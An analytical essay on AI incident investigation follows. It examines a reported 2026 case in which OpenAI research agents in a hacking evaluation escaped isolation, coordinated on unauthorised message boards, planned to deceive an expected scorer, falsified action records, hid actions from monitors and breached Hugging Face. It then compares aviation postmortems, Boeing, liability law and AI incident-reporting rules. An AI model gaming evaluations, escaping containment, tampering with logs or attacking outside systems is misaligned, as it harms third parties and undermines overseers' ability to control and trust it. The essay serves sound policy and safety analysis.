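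Press accounts changed as OpenAI disclosed more. On 10 August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff had not noticed the agents' behaviour for weeks. After the report came out, Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company had known as far back as late May. More precisely, one team knew something in late May, and the on-call responders knew more in late June. A useful postmortem would explain what happened to that information.

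### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe. On 19 July an alarm again led OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. By then the agents had been back online for eleven days.

The next day the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up and had found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the unreleased research model that had done most of the damage.

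OpenAI's alarm on 19 July did not point to Hugging Face, so OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders partly by comparing information with Hugging Face. This might have taken longer if Hugging Face had not disclosed the intrusion.

### OpenAI's explanation of the cause

ExploitGym asks a model to break into a program through one specified weakness and to bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely than any other to come up there:

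(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times as likely.

This association is strong, and a plausible explanation is that an agent that can't solve its task starts looking for another way to score. But agents also work longest on unsolved tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the message board. The data don't show how much of the effect came from impossible tasks and how much from agents working longer on hard ones.

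ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken through the specified weakness, according to the outside researchers' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). If both this estimate and the 22% figure are right, models must have passed some of these tasks by a route the test did not intend. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so it would have counted such passes as successes. OpenAI may therefore have been overestimating its models' hacking ability, as well as provoking them to cheat.

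OpenAI also searched the written reasoning from millions of runs to find how the behaviour arose in training. It found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to copy it, submitted the copy and received a reward. Such probing of the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious. OpenAI thinks the messages grew out of training in which agents learned to cooperate through an official tool.

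This agrees with the experiments in which Jose and Stastny rewarded a model for cheating on coding problems, but the evidence is weaker because OpenAI observed a trend during training and did not compare the model with one trained with the loopholes closed. A model could also get better at finding ways around obstacles only because it was becoming more capable.

The most convincing test came after the incident, when OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI ran it with the harness and system prompt that customers' agents use. In preliminary results, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100.

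OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own findings fit this description poorly, since the message boards went back to May and had appeared during training. OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models had shown a general tendency to set up improvised boards since at least May.

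Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objects to stories about models going rogue. She argues that this framing lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering practice while making its products look powerful. Her criticism applies more to the headlines than to the technical report, in which OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to its own broken tasks, faulty rewards and weak isolation. It does apply to the report's closing table, which lists nearly 70 events, most of them timed to the minute and nearly all of them actions by agents. The team's observation in May, the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July appear only in the main text.

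### A plan in four parts

Under its plan, OpenAI is cutting research systems off from the internet and adding independent layers of isolation. It is also extending automated review of models' written reasoning, which had mostly covered internal coding agents, to training and evaluations. For alignment, it promises better rewards, more testing of unreleased models, and thresholds for intervening during a training run. For incident response, it promises written triggers for escalation and a clear statement of who may pause or stop an activity.

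One new rule could have changed what happened on 27 June, when staff apparently looked for a reason to stop the run and found none. When a serious alert reaches the safety, security and research teams, they now have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Much of the rest of OpenAI's plan describes future work, without deadlines. OpenAI says it will identify "with more specificity" which teams must take part in a response, so it had not yet settled who was responsible when it published the plan.

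### What would a blameless account of 27 June contain?

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." It says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so the technical report covers the agents' actions and leaves the human response to that review.

Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the report gives essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words, and none of the employees' reasoning. The outside researchers supplied the models' side, but nobody has supplied the employees'.

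The published account of 27 June is a single sentence about advice, and it doesn't identify who received the advice or who made the decision. At least two different stories would fit it. In the first, an engineer has spent months dismissing alarms from hacking tests. Her instructions tell her to stop a run only if it threatens customers' data, and she has never heard of the team that saw agents online in May. In the second, a responder wants to stop the run but lacks the authority, and asks a manager who needs the results that week. The remedy in the first case would be better instructions and shared records, and in the second it would be a change in who decides. Both the engineer and the responder could pass Reason's substitution test, and either story could be told without naming anyone.

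An account that Allspaw would recognise would say

- what the alarm showed, and how long the responders had to interpret it;
- how often similar alarms had turned out to be harmless;
- whether the responders knew what the internal team had seen in May;
- whom they advised, who could have stopped the run, and what stopping would have cost;
- whom they told about the message board, and why the leaders handling the crash on 5 July didn't know about it.

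It would ask the same about the restart on 7 July, which is harder to understand because responders had by then found that something had taken control of the server. Fixing the known weaknesses and resuming within two days may have seemed reasonable to people who thought they had dealt with a software flaw, but that is a guess only the people involved could confirm. In a similar case in 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround after fixing only one of the two faults behind it.

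### Three outsiders, six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which had recently proposed standing investigations of this kind, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, for six days in all.

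The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They spoke at some length with nine of the company's researchers. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so the researchers checked how complete the selection was. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, though many individual transcripts had gaps.

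The inquiry's conclusions would have been substantially different if it had ended after the two days originally planned. For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received nearly 1,200, many of them new. Cotra later said that their view of the incident had "changed in big ways" during the six days, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

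The agreement set seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is fair, although the answer places part of the responsibility on the outside developers of ExploitGym.

The researchers' review covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That excluded the message boards in training in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies. The researchers could therefore examine the agents during the period when the on-call staff gave their advice, but could not assess whether the advice was sound.

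They also could not run the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant they couldn't replay the incident with one detail changed.

### Who could edit the report?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed thirty quotations in the published one, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked where they did so. They and OpenAI also agreed on an opening statement that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

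Wijk and colleagues also knew while drafting that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders next time. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their conclusions. Disclosing this makes the report more trustworthy but doesn't remove the incentive to be tactful. The NTSB doesn't have that incentive because it can investigate without an invitation.

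A New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, described the terms more harshly, reporting that OpenAI had dictated them and let the researchers read the logs only in its offices, where they stayed until ten each night. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the paper that the inquiry had arguably missed the most important part, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Khlaaf said outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

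OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers and supported publication. It said the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry" and that it would use what it learned to improve later investigations. Both sides have a point. Neither side cited a law requiring OpenAI to admit anyone, and OpenAI supplied more data when the researchers asked. But OpenAI was also the company under investigation, and it decided which of its own actions the researchers could study.

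### The suspect as research assistant

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on that model.

The assistants produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that a careful person would probably have avoided. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported that an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another assistant to review the case, it suggested that the earlier assistant had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk told The New York Times that the models were "very credulous",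 and Greenblatt called the project a "slop-vestigation".

The researchers noticed no outright lies, but said they might have missed some. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports their warning that relying on OpenAI's models could weaken the findings. The free credits are a smaller concern, since the researchers used them up on the investigation and could not keep them as a fee. Comparing the answers with those of another developer's model would have been useful, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor process its transcripts.

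### What were the agents after?

The two reports agree that the agents were trying to cheat but differ on what they hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and describes the attack as an attempt to steal answers.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents hardly needed the answers, because within hours of starting the new message board they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They held back from submitting these flags because they expected the scoring system to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified weakness. About 1,200 agents used the board, and many worked on ways to deceive the check they expected. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find records that showed how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check,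 so an agent that submitted the calculated flag would have passed.

The difference affects the remedy. If agents break into companies to steal answers, a developer should keep the answers off the internet. That wouldn't stop agents that already have the answers and are worried about the scorer. They need an acceptable way to end an impossible task, such as reporting that it is impossible without being penalized. OpenAI seems to agree, since the blog post that accompanied its report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has a section headed "Difficult tasks without a safe exit".

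The outsiders' account of the motive is more convincing, though it depends on written reasoning that a credulous model helped to interpret. However that reasoning is interpreted, the agents had a working method for producing flags before they attacked Hugging Face, and one of them had confirmed it against a real flag, so wanting answers doesn't by itself explain the attack.

The reports also differ on tampering. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to falsify records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had made the record show a different action from the one it took. All the cases they found were small tests. The two statements may be compatible if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the transcripts it gave the researchers, but this is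 not clear from either document. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Investigators who rely on logs need to know which version to trust, so OpenAI ought to explain the difference.

### The September pause

In September, isolation failed again when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The equivalent steps had taken eleven days in July.

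OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the pause on 26 September and linked it to a disclosure hours earlier that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI's later account links the pause to the September escape. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, which means it began on 20 September, several days before the public heard of it. In the same weeks, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in internal tests.

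During the pause, OpenAI moved frontier training into offline environments and had teams of agents try to break out of them, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The agents found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. OpenAI also says the agents found no route that was both easy to use and undetectable by its monitors.

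OpenAI also replayed the recorded July incident through its new monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is good evidence about detection, although the designers already knew what the system had to find. It doesn't test how people respond to an alert, which was the weak point in June, when responders traced an alarm to the right evaluation but the run continued. The September response is better evidence about that because a person had to act.

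Other outside findings also suggest caution about the monitoring. In a separate pilot between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from it. OpenAI said it had since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The terms were also more restrictive than in August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a broad summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

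### The two reports against the eight norms

| Norm | OpenAI's report | Wijk and colleagues' report |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers set beforehand | None stated; escalation triggers promised | None; the parties agreed on the inquiry after the event |
| Dated timeline, and who knew what | To the minute for the agents, a few sentences for the staff | Detailed for the agents from 8 to 13 July, staff out of scope |
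| Causes past the last person's act | Broken tasks, rewarded cheating and weak isolation; nothing on management | Impossible tasks and a false expectation about scoring; training out of scope |
| Why the checks missed it | Good on the technology, silent on why the run continued | Out of scope |
| Fixes with owners and dates | Four-part plan, some of it done; no named owners or deadlines | Out of scope |
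| Wide publication | Public, 37 days after discovery | Public the same day, with a statement on redactions |
| Nobody punished for an honest error | Names no culprit | Names no culprit |
| Independent investigators with preserved evidence | Invited them and kept the evidence | Unpaid and candid, but OpenAI set the scope and they could not run the main model |

OpenAI handled publication of the Hugging Face intrusion well but did worse with incidents that affected others. In May, its agents had also turned a German wiki for programmers into a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. Two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August by searching the open web, according to The Next Web. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published it, although officials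 had known for weeks.

Parse, a startup, later found nearly a million web links that the agents had created during the July attack. According to DT Next's *How OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, OpenAI told reporters that reviewing all such activity and notifying those affected would take months. By 23 October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Checking that many cases takes time, but OpenAI could have sent a short notice to the wiki's owners and the public before finishing the review.

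In October, OpenAI raised questions about the norm against punishment when it dismissed several safety staff who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), three of them published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The two sides dispute the reasons, so the dismissals don't show that anyone lost a job for being candid. But colleagues who know what happened in June will have noticed the dismissals, which makes it more important for OpenAI to explain how it separates honest errors and honest criticism from misconduct.

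### The review of the human response

OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its people respond to such incidents. Press reports on its October and November announcements cover isolation, monitoring and outside evaluators but don't mention the review's results. OpenAI may have published them with less publicity, or may still be working on them as of December.

The next round of outside work seems unlikely to fill the gap. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will study its models and safeguards from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

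The terms Apollo Research has published are better than the earlier ones in some respects. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redaction limits its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Much of what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June probably exists only in their memories, so an investigator working under similar terms could hear their full account and be unable to publish it.

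In November California sued OpenAI, which gives the company another reason to be careful about what it discloses. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). Engineers at other AI companies most need to read a frank account of who knew about the message board in June and why the run continued, but that account is also what the state's lawyers would most like to have.

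## Should a company be spared blame for a risk it chose to take?

In its lawsuit, California treats the Hugging Face intrusion as the result of a choice, which is a more serious charge than bad advice from someone on call on 27 June. Blameless postmortems developed to protect people like the on-call staff. It is much less clear that they should also protect the executives who decide how fast to train, how much to test and when to release.

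### Slips and choices

Allspaw's case for withholding blame depends on the mistake being unintended. Punishing the engineer who set off Google's satellite wipe would not have deterred the next engineer, who wouldn't have meant to do it either, and Google would have lost a candid account of what happened. An executive who releases a model early has usually weighed the benefit against the risk, and would weigh them differently if the company stood to lose more. The same reasoning about incentives therefore supports penalties for the executive's decision.

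Suppose, to take an invented case, that a company can delay a release by two weeks to run more tests. The delay costs it $20 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident by two percentage points. Under a rule that American courts have used since 1947, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < p × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, p is how much it reduces the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Here p × L is $100 million, so the company ought to wait. But if it expects to pay only a tenth of the loss, because most victims won't sue or can't prove the cause, waiting saves it only $10 million on average. Releasing at once is then the profitable choice, and a postmortem that explains sympathetically why the release manager approved the launch leaves the calculation as it was. Making the company pay for the whole loss would change it.

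Several of the failures in earlier sections followed from a company's decision to take a risk. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic accepted slightly worse answers from Claude Code in exchange for speed. Both choices were deliberate, but it would be unfair to call either reckless without knowing how much harm the decision-makers expected.

Executives can answer that they also work inside a system. Their rivals release quickly, their investors expect growth, and another chief executive would probably have decided the same way. Reason's substitution test would then clear everybody in the industry. But the test assumes that the rest of the profession behaves sensibly, which is in dispute when a whole industry is hurrying. An American appeals court rejected a similar defence in 1932, after tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost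 their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable because a whole trade can be slow to adopt an available precaution.

A reasonable answer is that blamelessness applies to individuals and liability to companies. A company can decline to discipline its release manager, publish what she knew and why she approved the launch, and still compensate the people the release harmed. Aviation's treaty rules assume a similar division, since they keep safety investigations separate from court proceedings. Boeing's 737 MAX is a hard test of this division because the company had made deliberate decisions about risk, and investigators and prosecutors were working during the same years.

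### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It also had a commercial reason to avoid a simulator training requirement, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed such training. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, and let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

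Indonesia's investigators published their final report on the first crash in October 2019. They listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, the reliance on one sensor, missing information in the manuals, and a replacement sensor that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated. They accused no one, as the treaty requires, but Boeing's design decisions are prominent in their findings.

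The US Justice Department was running a criminal inquiry over the same period. In January 2021 it charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty. The rest was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead. The charge concerned two technical pilots who had misled the FAA about MCAS, and the Department said that senior management had not facilitated the deception. Prosecutors tried only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against Boeing at the government's request, although he wrote that he did not think this served the public interest.

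So the safety investigators traced the causes further up the organisation than the prosecutors did. A fraud charge requires a specific deception by specific people, and prosecutors identified two mid-level pilots. The people who had accepted the single sensor or the promise to Southwest faced no criminal charge. Boeing's chief executive lost his job and later paid a $1 million civil penalty for misleading investors. The company did pay a large sum, which supports the reply, but people who hoped the courts would reach the decision-makers have reason to be disappointed.

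The prosecution also made an important witness less candid. The technical pilot who later stood trial refused to give prosecutors documents, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

The NTSB managed the conflict better in 2024. That January a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the four bolts that held it. Nobody died. The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry while the Board was still trying to interview the factory crew. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the Board, wrote to senators that focusing on workers' names might discourage others from coming forward, and she told her staff to protect their identities. In June 2025 the Board concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and supervise its factory workers.

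The Board protected the workers and still named the company. It could do so because it did not need Boeing's permission to investigate or its approval of the findings. No public body appears to have that authority over a failure at an AI company, so a company that does not blame its staff often escapes scrutiny of its own decisions too.

### What a candid account costs its author

OpenAI's long post about sycophancy is the most open account any AI company has given of a bad release decision. Four former federal technology officials then used it against the company in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written partly for enforcement agencies. They quote OpenAI's admissions that it had no sycophancy evaluation and that its testers had doubts, and treat these as signs that the update was premature. They also list earlier decisions that had worried safety experts, such as breaking up a safety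 team in 2024 and reportedly cutting the time for safety tests weeks before the update.

The brief ends with questions about who authorised the release, what internal messages show the company knew about sycophancy before 25 April, which reports from testers and researchers exist, and what the company did about them. These are fair questions, and a good postmortem would answer several of them. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask them too, and since August 2025 several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a relative's suicide. OpenAI's critics would have had much less to quote if it had published only its short post.

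Under American rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent before it, so OpenAI's new sycophancy tests should not count as proof of earlier negligence. But many courts don't extend the rule to a company's analysis of what went wrong, and a company's published statements are generally admissible against it.

Companies often investigate through outside lawyers because confidential communications made to obtain legal advice are privileged. Documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit have similar protection, although the underlying facts do not. But in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on the bank's data breach, even though a law firm had directed the work. The bank already had a contract with the security firm for similar services, and it had shared the report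 with about fifty employees, four regulators and an accountant.

The retailer Target ran two inquiries into its own data breach, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers, and in 2015 a court let it withhold most of the second. This protects the company but hinders learning, because sharing a privileged document widely can end the privilege. The safest course for the company is to publish the technical causes and discuss the decisions only with lawyers. OpenAI's August report made a similar division, leaving the human response to a separate review. OpenAI has not attributed this to legal advice, and it may simply have finished the technical part first.

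AI companies' postmortems seem to have no equivalent of aviation's legal protections, although Congress has written similar ones for other fields. A 2005 law makes certain reports about medical errors privileged when a hospital sends them to a patient safety organisation. A 2022 law covers companies in critical sectors that report cyberattacks to the federal cybersecurity agency. It keeps the report and any drafts made solely to prepare it out of court, but leaves the company's other records open to discovery. Either law could be a template for protecting a developer's explanation of its own model's behaviour.

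### What must a company report?

Four sets of rules deal with serious AI incidents. The EU's and California's are in effect, and New York's and Illinois's reporting duties begin on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary, gives the details. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories report when a model causes harm or when they reasonably suspect that it did. Latham & Watkins's *EU AI Act* notes that the code leaves open the criteria for deciding what to report, so companies have some discretion over borderline cases.

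It is the only one of the four that requires an analysis of causes. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report includes the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, and a root cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them. Ezell and colleagues examined a draft of the code and found that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what evidence to use. Connecting an output to the model's training is hard, so two companies could satisfy the requirement with work of very different quality.

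California's rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds;
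- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois use the same four categories. On the published facts, the flattery, the goblins, the faults in Claude Code and Grok's praise of Hitler would not have met any of them. The Hugging Face intrusion might meet the fourth. Its agents worked on deceiving a check they expected, and some falsely recorded actions they had not taken. The evaluation was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of the developer. But a company could argue that small tests of false records did not materially raise catastrophic risk. If the category applied, OpenAI had until about 4 August to file. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders would not know whether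 it did.

| Rules | Deadline | Recipient | Must the report analyse causes? | Protection for the company and its staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, longer for other harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Yes | A voluntary code cannot grant immunity from lawsuits |
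| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risk, a suitable authority such as the police | No | Closed to public-records requests; bans retaliation against certain staff who report dangers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risk, a suitable authority | No | Closed to public-records requests; no whistleblower provisions |
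| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | The emergency management agency and the attorney general; for imminent risk, a suitable authority | No | Closed to public-records requests; whistleblower rules |

The states require little detail in incident reports. A report to California must include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may add to it later but doesn't have to. The 72-hour deadline is too short to analyze causes, but the laws could have required a second report after a few months, as aviation rules do.

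Other companies won't learn much from these reports either. The public can't obtain their contents through records requests, and companies' trade-secret claims may limit what even legislators see (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the bill requires it to be anonymised and aggregated. A developer couldn't use a count of incidents at unnamed companies to check its own test environment, whereas NASA's alerts describe the specific hazard to pilots and airlines.

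Keeping a report confidential from the public also does not by itself protect the company in court. None of the reporting clauses in the three state laws prevents prosecutors from using what a company has filed. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the office that receives reports must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. In Illinois the attorney general gets the report directly. IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue under it but leaves duties under other laws intact. A developer can still argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, so its lawyers have a reason to keep admissions out of the short statement.

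The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million in California. In New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are far less than the $20 million that a two-week delay costs the company in the invented example. The laws can give governments more information, but they don't replace liability.

### The whistleblower and the engineer who erred

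California's law bars developers from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain colleagues. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

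LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although developers gave evaluation work to Irregular and METR. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a developer change what it does.

California also protects different people than aviation does. A pilot who misreads an altitude can avoid a penalty by reporting her own mistake, whereas California protects an employee who reports danger or lawbreaking by her employer. An engineer who wants to explain that she advised letting the run continue on 27 June would get little protection, because the company could say it was disciplining her for the advice, not for disclosing it. A court might not believe the company, but she would be taking a considerable risk.

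### What Illinois's auditors will see

Illinois goes further than the other two states. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

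These auditors will check whether a company follows its published safety framework, a narrower job than investigating an accident. Still, the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor must assess whether the senior staff responsible for carrying out the framework have real authority. An auditor at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 could have asked who had the power to stop an evaluation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires audits.

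### A confidential system or an investigation board?

Neither an annual audit nor a 72-hour notice explains why an agent misbehaved. METR called for deeper investigations soon after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The agents had escaped from test environments, given themselves extra privileges, invented results or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents show that the problem is common to the industry, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed information voluntarily.

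METR wants companies to log such incidents and independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would first establish what happened: which models took part, what safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the origin of the behavior in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. For this they would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally they would also ask for ablations. Wijk and colleagues had only part of this access at OpenAI.

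The request for access to training is ambitious but well judged, though METR's proposal would still depend on the developer's consent. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the researchers but wanted access and editorial independence like the NTSB's, imposed by law if companies won't grant it. A board with those powers would choose which incidents to investigate, demand the records, and publish without the company's permission.

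A confidential reporting system would be cheaper and could catch problems before anyone had to investigate them. But it would be hard to copy from aviation. The FAA can promise pilots leniency because it would otherwise penalise them. An AI engineer has more to fear from her employer and from lawsuits, so a government office could offer her little unless a law also stopped her employer from punishing honest errors she reported and kept her reports out of court. Removing her name might not hide her identity either, since only a handful of people knew in late May that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet, whereas thousands of pilots fly into the same airport.

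### Secrets, staff and capture

Companies can object that outside investigators would expose trade secrets and weaken security, and METR's own rules show that the concern is serious. METR (2026) puts information about training processes and internal incidents in the highest of its four data sensitivity classes, above unreleased models' hidden reasoning. An inquiry into root causes needs information about both the training and the incidents. Transcripts of successful attacks may also contain methods that other attackers could use.

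Confidentiality is a good reason to control access to documents, but a weak reason to refuse it. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' notes and require them to read documents on the premises, and METR has its own protocols for handling confidential material. California requires developers who redact their safety frameworks to describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and to keep the full version for five years. Applying that rule to incident reports would let an investigator or a court check later whether a company had redacted trade secrets or embarrassing information.

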